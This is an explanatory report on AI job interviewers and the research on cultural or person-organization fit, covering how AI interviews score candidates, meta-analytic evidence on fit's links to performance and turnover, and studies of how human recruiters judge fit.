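# What an AI interviewer should optimize when "cultural fit" is disputed

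## What is an AI interviewer, and what do employers mean by cultural fit?

An AI interviewer is software that asks a job candidate questions, records the answers and may score or rank them. Employers use it mostly at the start of hiring, when there are far more applicants than recruiters have time to interview. Many employers also want to know at that stage whether a candidate suits the company as well as the job. Recruiters call this cultural fit, and psychologists study it as person-organization fit. Researchers disagree about what fit is and how much employers should select for it, but anyone who builds software to score it has to choose a definition, openly or by default.

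AI interviews have quickly become common. Mearian's *Employers are Using AI to Interview You* (2025) reported a survey of 1,084 organizations in which 21% of the US respondents used generative AI to conduct at least their first interviews. Greenhouse's *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (2026) reported that 63% of 1,200 Americans surveyed had been through one, up 13 percentage points from six months earlier. The share of job seekers can be higher than the share of employers because one person applies to many employers, though Greenhouse sells hiring software and has a commercial interest in the trend. The interviews take place by text chat, voice or video. SHRM's *The Rise of the AI Interviewers* (2026), a feature from the American association of human-resources professionals, reported that adoption is strongest where one campaign draws hundreds or thousands of applicants, such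 as frontline and campus hiring.

### How an AI interview runs

Someone first has to choose the questions. In the product that the vendor describes in HireVue's *AI Interviewer*, software drafts questions and a scoring guide, or rubric, from the job description, and the employer edits and approves both. The recruitment platform micro1 starts from skills. Its system turns a job description into a list of skills and asks an opening question about each, in a conversation of 30 to 40 minutes, as Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*. (Two of the authors list micro1 as an affiliation.)

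A spoken interview uses three programs that run in a loop. Speech recognition turns the candidate's words into text. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, composes a reply. A speech synthesizer reads the reply aloud, with stress and intonation. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) lists what can go wrong: background noise, unfamiliar accents, long pauses as one program passes its output to the next, and a model that goes off topic or makes things up. If speech recognition makes an error, the person or program that later scores the transcript will score the wrong words.

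Unlike a questionnaire, these systems ask follow-up questions live. *PolyInterview* (2026) describes how one interview-practice tool does this. The software checks each answer for contradiction, clarity and interest, and asks a further question if the answer leaves something unresolved. It moves on when the answer is clear enough, when time for that part runs out, or when it reaches a limit of one, two or three follow-ups, depending on the difficulty setting. Such limits keep candidates' interviews roughly comparable, but people who give different first answers will still face different second questions.

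The conversation is recorded and usually transcribed, and some employers analyze more than the words. HR Tech Feed's *1 in 3 Companies Anticipate AI Running Their Entire Hiring Process* reported on a Resume.org survey of 1,399 US workers who knew their companies' hiring practices. Among the companies that used AI for interviews, 59% assessed tone or body language and 58% collected facial recognition data. Only half of those companies let AI conduct the interview itself.

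Some systems then score the interview. On micro1's platform, a language model reads the transcript and any coding exercise and rates each skill on a four-point scale from "Not Familiar" to "Senior". The platform combines these ratings into a score from 0 to 100. Aka and colleagues could not inspect the model's instructions or the formula for the combined score, because micro1 keeps both secret. Recruiters also get a link to the video and transcript but typically don't open it, so the ratings are usually all they know of the interview.

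Once every candidate has a score, ranking them takes no further effort, but employers must still decide whether a person or software acts on the ranking. Greenhouse uses an AI interviewer for some of its own vacancies and, in *Transforming hiring with Voice AI interviews*, promises that a manager will review every assessment before making a decision. Reworked's *AI Interview Agents Redefine the Job Application* describes agents that score answers and advance candidates with no recruiter involved. In a third case, which is easy to miss, a person makes the final choice after software has already removed some of the candidates. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) classifies this as "automated intermediate" authority, separate from recommending and from deciding. None of the 40 works in that review establishes that software can safely make the final employment decision.

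An AI interviewer can also collect information without scoring candidates. Jabarian and Henkel studied a firm in the Philippines that recruits customer-service staff. Its AI voice agent followed the same interview guide as the human recruiters, covering up to 14 topics, starting with location and shift hours and then moving to career goals, experience and education. The agent produced no evaluation. A human recruiter reviewed the recording, transcript and test results, rated the interview on a three-point scale and decided whether to make an offer. The 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms* calls such agents "information-collection technologies".

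Designers of an interviewer that only collects information need to decide what to ask. If it also scores answers, they need to decide what counts as a good answer, which for questions about fit means writing down what fit is. Leaving the scoring to recruiters only postpones this problem, because the choice of questions already determines what evidence the recruiters will have.

### What researchers mean by fit

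Commercial products often leave "cultural fit" undefined. MangoApps' *AI Cultural Fit Score in Candidate Screening* announces software that scores each applicant separately on skills, experience and cultural fit. MangoApps promises a breakdown of each score but does not say what the cultural fit score measures.

Researchers most often cite a definition from a 1996 review by the psychologist Amy Kristof. As quoted in QIC-WD's *Employee Fit*, a summary from an American workforce-development center, she defined person-organization fit as "the compatibility between people and organizations" that arises when at least one side "provides what the other needs", when the two "share similar fundamental characteristics", or both. This definition covers two different kinds of fit. Supplementary fit means that the candidate resembles the people already there, for instance by holding the same values. Complementary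 fit means that one side supplies what the other is missing. A firm of engineers that hires its first salesperson gains complementary fit, and so does an employee who wants autonomy and finds a job that offers it. A hiring manager who looks for supplementary fit will prefer another engineer to the salesperson.

Fit also depends on what the candidate is being matched to. Fit with a job depends on whether the candidate has the abilities the work demands and whether the work gives the candidate what he or she wants from it. Fit with an organization mainly concerns its values and goals. Researchers measure fit with a team and fit with a supervisor separately. *Person–Environment Fit* (De Cooman and Vleugels, 2022) reports that people can tell these levels apart and can fit well on one and badly on another. For example, a nurse may be excellent at nursing but disagree with a hospital's decision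 to put billing first.

Researchers also measure fit in two ways. Some ask employees how well they match their organization, which yields perceived fit. Others rate the person and the organization separately on the same list of values and compute the distance between the two profiles. The two methods agree only modestly. De Cooman and Vleugels suggest using computed fit for recruitment, because it compares stated attributes, while perceived fit may be more useful for predicting how existing employees will feel and act. An interviewer's fit rating is a third measure, an impression of a stranger, so findings about employees' sense of their own fit don't automatically apply to it.

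In 1987 the American psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed the attraction-selection-attrition model, which describes how a firm can drift toward uniformity without anyone intending it. People are drawn to organizations whose members seem like themselves, organizations select applicants who resemble current members, and those who turn out not to match tend to leave. Each step narrows the range of people a little, and the narrowing compounds because the people who remain do the next round of hiring.

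Schneider had personality and interests in mind. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, point out that people also react to age, ethnicity and education, and often use them to guess at personality. In 1995, Schneider and two colleagues accepted that the model's predictions should apply equally to demographic diversity. It is less clear whether uniformity hurts a firm. Jackson and Chung cite evidence that diverse workplaces have more conflict and turnover, but also that they innovate more and make better strategic decisions. In their 2023 review, *Person-organization fit theory and research*, Kristof-Brown, Schneider and Su still called it unknown whether fit is always desirable for organizations, particularly with regard to diversity.

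Support for the model's separate steps varies too. Bretz, Ash and Dreher tested the first step in *Do People Make the Place?* by giving participants job offers from two organizations and recording which offer each accepted. Of the needs measured, only the need for achievement differed between the two groups, which is weak support for the idea that organizations attract distinct types of people. The selection step is the one an AI interviewer affects. If a scoring rule includes a recruiter's preference for similar people, that preference affects every applicant rather than only those the recruiter meets.

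### One candidate, four verdicts

In everyday hiring, "fit" can mean at least four things. Suppose Carla, who is 51, applies for a product manager job at a 60-person company that makes billing software for clinics.

| What "fit" means | The company | Carla | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared values | Puts honesty with customers first | Resigned from her last job over hidden fees | Fits |
| Matching personality | Outgoing, talkative staff | Reserved, with short answers | Does not fit |
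| Shared lifestyle | Climbing and drinks after work | Goes home to look after her father | Does not fit |
| Specific ways of working | Staff write decisions down and criticize drafts openly | Did both for ten years and prefers it | Fits |

A recruiter who takes fit to mean values would advance Carla, and one who takes it to mean personality would reject her, even if they agreed on every fact about her. A single fit rating hides this disagreement. If software averaged the four verdicts, Carla would look like a middling candidate, although none of the verdicts is middling. Even the personality verdict depends on which kind of fit the employer means, because a team of talkers may need someone who listens.

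Researchers do keep some of these apart. Westerman and Cyr's *An Integrative Analysis of Person-Organization Fit Theories* (2004) used separate measures of values, personality and work environment for 105 employees in six organizations. Vendors are more inclined to mix them. Mehta's *How AI Hiring Tools Shape a Positive Company Culture*, written for the vendor Interviewer.AI, says its product helps assess "values, work styles, communication fit and personality alignment". Another vendor, Sapia.ai, offers scoring and ranking for "values alignment" in *Find the right candidates*. Its *Cultural fit assessment* (2026) advises employers to define the behaviors they expect and measure those instead of similarity to the interviewer. DigitalHire's *The Role of AI Recruiting in Finding Cultural Fit* gives similar advice, with examples such as "documents decisions clearly", but also counts "communication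 tone" as a signal of fit. Carla would do well on documenting decisions, but her short answers might lose her the job if she were assessed on tone.

No vendor here advertises a lifestyle score. A candidate's lifestyle can still affect the assessment through small talk or an open question about what they enjoy outside work. Of the four meanings of cultural fit, lifestyle has the least to do with how someone does the job.

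### Correlation, criterion, validity and impact ratio

Whichever meaning an employer picks, correlation is the basic tool for judging how good the resulting score is. It measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together across a group of people. A correlation of 0 means they have no such relation, 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly, and a negative value means one tends to fall as the other rises. Suppose interview scores and later job performance both follow a bell curve. A candidate in the top half of interview scores then has a 50% chance of being in the top half for performance if the correlation is 0, about 60% if it is 0.3, and about 67% if it is 0.5.

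The criterion is the later work outcome that a score is meant to predict, and the choice of criterion can matter as much as the score. The firm that Jabarian and Henkel studied judged its hires by whether they started the job and stayed for a month. Aka and colleagues used a quicker measure, which was whether candidates passed a final interview with a hiring manager who had not seen the AI's report. They acknowledge that they did not observe long-run job performance. The result of a final interview is a convenient measure, but it is another human judgment. If the manager favors people like himself, a score that predicts his decisions well will partly predict which candidates resemble him.

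Validity is how well a score predicts an outcome, called the criterion, and researchers usually report it as the correlation between the two. A score therefore has a separate validity for each outcome. According to QIC-WD's summary, for example, person-organization fit is moderately related to turnover but only modestly related to job performance. An employer who hears that a fit score is "valid" should ask which outcome it predicts.

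Validity doesn't measure how a score affects different groups of applicants, so auditors compute the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If an employer selects 30 of 100 women and 45 of 100 men, the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.45, or 0.67. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign of discrimination but not proof of it. The ratio doesn't show why the rates differ or whether the score predicts anything. Choosing candidates from a large pool by coin toss would give a ratio close to 1, even though a coin toss has zero validity.

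In a small pool, one decision can change the ratio substantially. With ten candidates in each group, 3 selections against 5 give a ratio of 0.60, and one more selection in the first group raises it to 0.80. For its own checks, HireVue lists the ratio alongside a z-test, which estimates how likely a gap of the observed size would be by chance alone. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 30 and 45 in the example above about 3 times in 100.

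## Does cultural fit predict job performance or staying in the job?

Fit predicts how people feel about their job better than it predicts whether they stay, and it predicts their performance least well. Most of the evidence comes from meta-analyses, which average correlations across many studies and give larger studies more weight. The averages differ between meta-analyses, mainly because researchers measure fit in different ways and pool different studies.

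### What Arthur and colleagues found

In *The Use of Person–Organization Fit in Employment Decision Making* (2006), Arthur, Bell and colleagues held that employers who select for fit must have evidence that it predicts performance or turnover, as they must for any other selection test. The researchers collected 153 independent correlations between fit and some outcome. More than two thirds concerned work attitudes (job satisfaction, commitment to the organization and intention to quit), and only eight concerned turnover itself.

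| Outcome | Samples | People | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation | Lower 95% credibility value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 36 | 5,377 | 0.12 | 0.15 | −0.09 |
| Turnover | 8 | 2,476 | 0.21 | 0.24 | −0.06 |
| Work attitudes | 109 | 108,328 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

For turnover they reversed the sign, so a positive figure means that people who fit were more likely to stay.

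The corrected figures are higher because measurement error pulls correlations toward zero, and fit questionnaires and supervisors' performance ratings are both imperfect measures. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that isn't random error. If both reliabilities are 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.12 becomes 0.15. An employer still has to select on the imperfect questionnaire score, so the correlation it gets in practice is slightly lower than the corrected figure.

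The last column of the table shows how much the relation varies between settings. It gives the value that 95% of true correlations should exceed, which Arthur and colleagues estimated after allowing for chance and measurement error. For performance, that value is below zero. If the true correlations follow a bell curve with the mean and spread they reported, fit has no relation or an unfavorable one with performance in about one setting in six, with turnover in about one in ten, and with attitudes in about one in 75. The average correlation with performance is still likely to be positive, since the 95% confidence interval for the average observed correlation ran from 0.08 to 0.17. An employer can therefore be fairly sure that fit helps a little on average but can't assume that it helps at its own firm. Arthur and colleagues advised caution about using fit in hiring without a local study.

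They also tested one explanation for these relations, which is that people who fit are happier at work, and happier people perform somewhat better and leave less often. If so, the relation between fit and each outcome should shrink once the calculation also includes satisfaction, commitment and intention to quit. It fell from 0.15 to 0.06 for performance and from 0.24 to 0.12 for turnover. Attitudes therefore seem to account for part of the effect, and Arthur and colleagues worried that employers who select on fit may be choosing people who will be satisfied rather than people who will perform well.

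This is a weaker argument against using fit to predict performance than it looks. Nobody can measure a candidate's satisfaction with a job he or she hasn't started, so attitudes can't replace fit in a hiring decision. The whole 0.15 is useful for prediction, even if it comes through attitudes. The result matters more after hiring, because if fit works partly through satisfaction, a bad manager or low pay could cancel its benefit. The calculation also doesn't show whether fit came first, since people who are already content and doing well may report a good fit for that reason.

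Fit was also more strongly related to contextual performance, such as helping colleagues and supporting the organization, than to task performance, the duties in the job description. The corrected correlation was 0.22 for contextual performance and 0.10 for task performance. This is roughly what one would expect if shared values affect people's willingness more than their ability. The lower credibility value was again below zero for both.

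### Why other meta-analyses give different figures

Verquer, Beehr and Wagner covered only 21 studies and only attitudes in their earlier meta-analysis (2003). Arthur and colleagues got broadly similar results for those outcomes. Kristof-Brown, Zimmerman and Johnson (2005) included 110 studies of person-organization fit and a wider range of outcomes in *Consequences of Individuals' Fit at Work*. They found corrected correlations of 0.07 with overall performance, 0.13 with task performance and 0.27 with contextual performance. The correlation with turnover was −0.14, so people who fit the organization left less often, but this relation was weaker than the one Arthur and colleagues found.

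Hoffman and Woehr (2006), in *A quantitative review of the relationship between person–organization fit and behavioral outcomes*, reported more favorable results, describing fit's relations with performance, citizenship behavior (much the same thing as contextual performance) and turnover as weak to moderate. Tsai, Chen and Chen (2012), in *Incremental Validity of Person-Organization Fit Over the Big Five Personality Measures*, give Hoffman and Woehr's corrected correlations as 0.28 for task performance and 0.26 for citizenship behavior. Those figures probably apply only to measures that use separate sources to describe the person and the organization, because Tsai and colleagues quote Arthur and colleagues' estimate for that kind of measure, 0.12, rather than the overall 0.15.

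The estimates for performance run from 0.07 to 0.28, partly because the 0.07 from 2005 is an average over three groups of studies with different results. The correlation was 0.22 in studies where one person supplied all three ratings, 0.18 where a different person supplied each rating, and −0.02 where one person supplied two of the three. The last group contained 3,700 of the 5,827 people. Without it, the average would be about 0.20.

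One large study can have the same effect. When Kristof-Brown and colleagues dropped a single study of 13,388 people, the correlation between fit and organizational commitment rose from 0.51 to 0.65. The turnover estimates are even more sensitive to a single large study, because they come from eight samples in one meta-analysis and ten in the other.

Turnover records are better than tenure for testing whether fit predicts staying in the job. The 2005 meta-analysis found a correlation of only 0.03 between fit and tenure, but this doesn't show that fit is unrelated to staying. Tenure in those studies meant how long current employees had been there so far, so someone who joined last month and will stay for 20 years would count as having short tenure.

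Newer meta-analyses have mostly addressed other questions. *Fit Happens Globally* pooled 96 studies to compare East Asia, Europe and North America. *New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization* (2025) examined how new employees settle in, and described perceptions of fit as an important but relatively little-studied sign of adjustment. The figures from 2005 and 2006 are therefore still the main ones for hiring, although they are two decades old.

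### Who supplies the ratings

Suppose the billing-software company hires Carla, and a year later a researcher wants to know how well she fits. He could ask her how well her values match the company's. He could ask her to rate a list of values twice, once for herself and once for the company, and compute how closely the two sets of ratings match. Or he could compare her ratings of herself with her colleagues' ratings of the company. Kristof-Brown and her coauthors call these perceived, subjective and objective fit, although other researchers swap the first two names. The second and third methods both produce the "computed" fit described earlier, but only the third uses ratings from people other than Carla.

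The more the data depend on one person's opinion, the stronger the correlations become:

| Outcome | Asked directly | One person rates both sides | Separate sources | Meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.12 | Arthur and colleagues |
| Work attitudes | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.26 | Arthur and colleagues |
| Job satisfaction | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.29 | Kristof-Brown and colleagues, 2005 |
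| Organizational commitment | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.27 | Kristof-Brown and colleagues, 2005 |
| Intention to quit | −0.52 | −0.32 | −0.19 | Kristof-Brown and colleagues, 2005 |

One explanation is that the link between fit and satisfaction is inflated when people rate both themselves. If Carla has just had a row with her manager, she may mark down both her fit and her satisfaction, and the two answers will agree even if her values haven't changed. People also like to be consistent, so few would report that a company suits them badly and that they love working there.

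The 2005 meta-analysis sorted the studies of performance by who had supplied the ratings. For contextual performance, such as helping colleagues, the correlation with fit was 0.45 when the same person rated the employee, the organization and the performance. It fell to 0.27 when one person supplied two of the three ratings, and to 0.06 when each came from someone different. For task performance, the figures were 0.18, 0.14 and 0.04. Much of the apparent link between fit and helpfulness may therefore come from asking one person about both. However, the 0.06 rests on three samples with 629 people, and overall performance did not follow the same pattern.

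Direct questions may also measure fit better, because they let people weigh what matters to them, while a computed score usually gives every value the same weight. Carla may care far more about honesty with customers than about everything else on the list, and only the direct question would pick that up. Both explanations are probably partly right. But the evidence points toward inflation, because the gap between methods is much smaller for performance, which someone other than the employee usually rated, than for attitudes, which employees always reported themselves.

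How researchers compute the match also matters. Some add up the differences between the two profiles, and others correlate the profiles, which tests whether the person and the organization rank the values in the same order. Arthur and colleagues found a correlation with performance of 0.05 for summed differences and 0.13 for profile correlations. Neither method shows whether people got more or less of something than they wanted. Studies that keep the two ratings separate tend to find that getting less harms attitudes more than getting more does. If Carla wanted frank criticism and the company avoided it, she would probably mind more than a colleague who got more frankness than he wanted.

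An AI interviewer that compares a candidate's answers with a description of the company comes closest to the separate-source method, especially if a manager later rates the candidate's work. Employers should therefore expect correlations like those in the fourth column of the table. A high correlation between a vendor's fit score and employees' satisfaction is much weaker evidence if the employees supplied both measures.

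### What a correlation of 0.15 is worth in hiring

As before, suppose that scores and later performance both follow a bell curve. If their correlation is *r*, the share of above-median scorers who become above-median performers is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

The formula comes from geometry. In standard units, performance equals *r* times the fit score plus √(1 − *r*²) times a second part unrelated to fit. Plot each candidate's fit score against that second part, and the points form a cloud that is equally dense in every direction. Candidates with above-median fit fill half of it, or 180 degrees. Those who also perform above the median fill a wedge of 90 degrees plus the angle whose sine is *r*. For *r* = 0.15 that angle is 8.6 degrees, so 98.6/180, or 54.8%, of candidates with above-median fit also perform above the median.

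An employer who hired 100 people at random from the top half on fit would therefore get about 55 above-median performers, compared with 50 by chance. The 2005 estimate of 0.07 would give 52, and the 0.28 attributed to Hoffman and Woehr would give 59.

A more selective employer gains more. If it hires only the top tenth of applicants on fit, their average fit score is about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying that by the 0.15 correlation between fit and performance gives an expected performance 0.26 standard deviations above the average applicant's, or about the 60th percentile. That could be worthwhile for a firm with thousands of applicants and almost no cost per interview, if it had no better selection method.

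Better predictors seem to be available. Arthur and colleagues compared fit's correlation of 0.10 with task performance to published estimates of 0.51 for general mental ability and 0.40 for interpersonal skills in highly structured interviews. Years of education, known to be a weak predictor, also had a correlation of 0.10. The comparison is somewhat unfair to fit, because the figure for mental ability includes a correction for range restriction that Arthur and colleagues could not make for fit. In 2022 the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that such corrections had been too large and lowered the estimate for mental ability to 0.31, which would still give 60 above-median performers in 100.

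The figures for fit may be too low because of range restriction, which weakens a correlation when researchers see outcomes only for people who were hired. Every performance study that Arthur and colleagues found used existing employees, and the worst-fitting people may never have applied or may already have left. For attitudes, however, some studies did begin with applicants, and the correlation was 0.37 among applicants and 0.44 among existing employees, the opposite of what range restriction would produce. The effect on performance could still be larger among applicants, but these studies contain no direct evidence of that.

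Turnover needs a different calculation because people either leave or stay. Suppose 30 of every 100 employees leave within a year. With the correlation of 0.24 from Arthur and colleagues, about 21 of every 100 people in the better-fitting half would leave, compared with 39 of every 100 in the other half. With the 2005 figure of 0.14, the numbers would be about 25 and 35. Where training is expensive, even the smaller gap would save money.

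### Fit after the first day

Fit can change after hiring, although all these calculations treat it as something a candidate brings along, like a qualification. Kandler et al. (2024), in *A Multidisciplinary Perspective on Person-Environment Fit*, describe fit as malleable because people and workplaces change. New employees learn what colleagues expect, and organizations train and mentor them in it. A survey before and after hiring measures fit at only two points in this process.

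Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues (2018), in *Enculturation Trajectories*, used 10.24 million internal emails from a mid-sized technology firm to track employees' fit from month to month. They measured how closely the style of the emails an employee sent matched the style of those the employee received, using categories of words such as pronouns, negations and swearing. Someone who writes bluntly to colleagues who write bluntly fits well on this measure, whatever the topic. Newcomers who adapted quickly were less likely to be dismissed later, but no less likely to quit. Among employees who had adapted successfully, a later decline in fit tended to come before they quit.

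The results suggest that a single score on the day of hiring may not be enough to measure cultural fit. Two newcomers whose styles initially differ from their colleagues' by the same amount could end up very differently, depending on how fast they adapt. An employee can also fit in well at first and later drift away from their colleagues' style.

Lu, Chatman and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Sided Cultural Fit*, distinguished two things that an interviewer might easily confuse: whether a person shares the organization's values, and whether the person knows what colleagues value, regardless of agreeing with it. They combined survey answers with email data and found that people who perceived the culture accurately tended to behave like their colleagues, while people who shared its values tended to stay. Someone who understands the culture but doesn't share its values may therefore fit in at work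 and still be more likely to leave.

For hiring, this suggests that the ability to learn a culture may matter more than resemblance to it on arrival, at least for everyday conduct. But the email studies observed people whom a firm had already hired, so they did not test this as a way to select candidates. Adaptation speed also shows up over months, so an interviewer cannot observe it in half an hour. Asking how a candidate adjusted to an unfamiliar workplace may partly reveal it, but the email studies did not test such questions.

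An AI interviewer also can't simply reuse the email measure, because it compares messages between colleagues who write to each other regularly, and an interview transcript contains only an applicant's answers to a machine. Scoring how closely those answers resemble employees' emails would partly reward applicants who already write like the staff.

### The case for selecting on fit

Despite the modest correlations, there are serious arguments for selecting on fit. *A Consolidation of Competing Logics on Selecting for Fit* (Billsberry and Vleugels, 2023) sets them out before criticizing them, drawing partly on a 2019 review by Barrick and Parks-Leduc. That review describes the whole field as based on the belief that good matches bring benefits that would not otherwise occur. For employees, these include a sense of purpose and belonging, while misfit is associated with anxiety, exhaustion and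 cynicism. For employers, shared values may make colleagues easier to predict, talk to and trust. Candidates also look for employers they expect to suit them, so an employer that ignored fit would be ignoring something its applicants use to choose.

On this view, fit should not be judged mainly by individual performance, because the employer and the employee both lose when someone leaves after three months, even if that person did good work. In their 2023 review, Kristof-Brown and colleagues concluded that fit matters "quite a bit", especially for attitudes and turnover, and that it is generally desirable for individuals, although misfit can also have benefits.

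The best numbers for this argument come from Arthur and colleagues' data. For fit in values alone, the corrected correlation with turnover rose to 0.38, and its lower credibility value was above zero. If 30 in 100 employees leave in a year, that would mean about 16 in 100 leave from the better-fitting half and 44 in 100 from the other half. Fit in values had a correlation of just 0.14 with performance. The turnover estimate rests on only five samples and 942 people, so more data could easily change it. But it is consistent with the email research and with the theory that people whose values clash with their employer's tend to leave.

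Fit may also have incremental validity, meaning that it improves predictions made with the tests employers already use. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2007 study by McCulloch and Turban of call-center representatives, whose turnover is high. Adding fit to a cognitive ability test improved predictions of who stayed, but not of overall performance. Tsai and colleagues compared fit with a Big Five personality test among high-tech professionals in Taiwan, using a measure they built for those jobs from interviews with people in the field. Fit predicted contextual performance and commitment, and for some outcomes it added to what the personality test predicted. The participants already had their jobs, and the researchers measured fit and outcomes at about the same time, so this study is weaker evidence about hiring than one that follows applicants.

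The case for cultural fit is thus strongest when it means shared values, turnover is expensive and the aim is to keep people in the job. It is much weaker for other kinds of fit. In the 2005 meta-analysis, job satisfaction had a correlation of 0.51 with fit in values, 0.31 with fit in goals and only 0.08 with fit in personality. The personality figure comes from just 548 people, but it gives little support for rejecting Carla because she is quieter than the staff. The correlation may be low partly because people don't always want colleagues like themselves. Kristof-Brown and her coauthors cite a study in which extraverts felt more attracted to teams of introverts, and introverts to teams of extraverts.

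Even for values, higher fit scores may not always be better. Vleugels and Flatau‐Harrison (2023), in *Curvilinear relationships in person‐environment fit research*, surveyed 212 employees twice, four weeks apart. Their results suggest that attitudes keep improving as fit rises, while the relation between fit and behavior is curved. If that holds up, an employer could reasonably screen out candidates whose values seriously clash with its own, but would have less reason to rank the rest by fit.

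Billsberry and Vleugels argue that there is a more basic problem with applying this evidence to hiring, which is that researchers and recruiters have mixed up fit with an organization and fit with the people in it. The benefits in the literature are largely associated with fit with the organization, but employers typically assess whether the candidate will get on with the staff.

The 2005 meta-analysis suggests the same problem. Direct judgments of fit correlated 0.70 with the intention to hire a candidate and 0.50 with actual job offers. The correlations were 0.18 and 0.03 when researchers computed fit from separate descriptions of the person and the organization, or from one person's ratings of both. *Person–Environment Fit and Organizational Selection* (Kristof-Brown, Yang and Sekiguchi) likewise reports that perceived fit predicts recruiters' intentions strongly and actual hiring decisions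 less strongly. Recruiters evidently act on their impressions of fit, but those impressions are only weakly related to the match that researchers calculate.

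## What are human interviewers responding to when they judge fit?

When interviewers judge fit, they respond largely to how much they like a candidate and how similar the candidate seems to themselves or their colleagues, and much less to the candidate's actual values. It is harder to tell whether this similarity helps the employer, because most studies of recruiters end at the hiring decision.

### What fit meant at elite firms

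Rivera (2012), in *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, studied top American law firms, investment banks and consultancies. Between 2006 and 2008 she interviewed 120 people involved in hiring, 40 from each industry, about candidates they had recently met. Those who screened résumés also talked her through their opinions of several invented ones. She spent nine months as an unpaid recruiting intern at one firm, where she could not watch the job interviews but talked to interviewers afterwards and sat in on the meetings that chose among the candidates. Rivera had planned to study gender, but turned to similarity because it came up so often.

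The firms required their interviewers to assess fit. Rivera asked people to rank the criteria they used in interviews, and fit came first for 30 of the 40 at law firms, 26 of the 40 at banks and 16 of the 40 at consultancies. By fit they mostly meant a candidate's leisure interests, background and manner, which is close to the lifestyle verdict on Carla. About four-fifths used some version of the "airplane test", judging whether they would enjoy being stuck at an airport with the candidate.

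The format of the interviews may explain the industries' ranking on fit. Law firms relied on informal conversation, banks added some basic finance questions, and consultancies had candidates work through a business problem for 20 to 30 minutes, which gave interviewers something other than rapport to judge. The social demands of the jobs seem to explain the ranking less well. New consultants do the most work with teams and clients, and new lawyers the least, so if fit were just the interviewers' word for the social skills the job demands, consultancies should have cared about it most. With only three industries, which differ in other ways too, the explanation based on format is plausible but untested.

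Rivera describes three ways similarity raised a candidate's chances. One was organizational: firms wrote fit into their official criteria, and staff screened résumés for people who matched the firm's self-image. Blake, one of the invented candidates, had good enough grades, relevant experience and an interest in lacrosse, squash and rowing. A hiring manager at a self-described "scrappy" law firm rejected him because of those sports, while an HR manager at a more patrician bank picked him and mentioned his lacrosse as a reason.

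Similarity also influenced judgments cognitively, because interviewers understood backgrounds like their own better and used their own careers as a model of merit. One consultant, a former college athlete, ranked the two athletes among the invented candidates first and second. He declined to interview the others, who had higher grades from more prestigious schools and relevant work experience. He explained that he knew how much commitment top-level college sport takes, but knew less about what it takes to edit a publication or run a club.

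The third route was emotional. Candidates needed an interviewer who would argue for them in the final meeting, and shared interests were among the most reliable ways to make an interviewer enthusiastic. That enthusiasm could also change the interview. One banker admitted that when he was getting on well with a candidate, he skipped the numerical questions so that he wouldn't have to see the person struggle. Neither someone rereading the interview notes nor a model trained on his ratings could correct for this, because the notes contain no sign of the weakness he avoided testing.

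### What Rivera's study cannot show

Of the 120 people, 117 used the organizational route at least once when discussing a candidate, and at least 94 used each of the other two. These figures show how common such reasoning was, but not how many decisions it changed. The invented résumés differed in several respects at once, so they were prompts for conversation rather than an experiment. Rivera observed meetings at only one firm.

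The setting probably made similarity more important than it is elsewhere. Applicants came from prestigious universities and had already passed a résumé screen, so they differed less in ability than an ordinary applicant pool would. Rivera expects similarity to matter less where interviews are highly standardized or technical. But she argues that interviewers did have other information to use, since candidates still varied in class rank, coursework and experience. At the firm she observed, résumé characteristics predicted neither interview ratings nor hiring decisions.

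That firm hired women and members of ethnic minorities at higher rates than it hired men and white applicants, so shared taste was not simply a cover for preferring white men. Rivera worried most about social class bias, because many of the favored pastimes take years of parents' money and time. Her study did not examine whether hiring for similarity made the firms perform better or worse.

### Whose values do recruiters compare candidates with?

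*Judgments of Fit in the Selection Process* (Adkins, Russell and Werbel, 1994) found that recruiters rated applicants as a better fit when the applicants' values were closer to the recruiter's own. The study used real interviews at a university placement center and measured the values of the applicants, the recruiters and the recruiters' organizations. Fit ratings were not related to how well an applicant's values matched the organization's values as the recruiter saw them, which is the comparison recruiters should make if fit means shared values. Recruiters' ratings of general employability showed the same pattern, but matching values did not predict who got a second interview.

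In *Interviewers' Perceptions of Person-Organization Fit and Organizational Selection Decisions*, Cable and Judge (1997) analyzed 38 recruiters' judgments of 93 applicants for real jobs. Each recruiter sorted 40 values from most to least characteristic, once for the organization and once for the applicant. The applicants sorted the same values to describe themselves. This let Cable and Judge compare the match recruiters perceived with the actual match, based on the applicants' own descriptions.

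| Measure | Correlation with the recruiter's fit rating |
|---|---|
| Perceived match in values | 0.64 |
| How much the recruiter liked the applicant | 0.51 |
| Physical attractiveness, as the recruiter rated it | 0.31 |
| Grade point average | 0.22 |
| Actual match in values | 0.16 |
| Work experience | −0.11 |

In a sample of this size, a correlation below about 0.19 could easily be due to chance. Even if the correlation of 0.16 is real, it is small. Assuming the same bell curve as earlier, an applicant in the better-matching half would have about a 55% chance of an above-median fit rating, compared with 50% if recruiters rated at random.

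Cable and Judge were more positive about recruiters' accuracy. They found a correlation of 0.23 between perceived and actual match, which is unlikely to be due to chance, and concluded that interviewers can judge values with significant accuracy. They also acknowledged that the relation was small and that recruiters' inferences were often wrong, at least from the applicants' point of view. Recruiters seem to learn a little about a candidate's values in an interview.

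Recruiters may also have compared values less carefully than the 0.64 suggests. They described each applicant's values when they rated fit, so a recruiter who liked someone may have credited that person with the right values. When Cable and Judge added a link from liking to perceived match, their statistical model described the data better.

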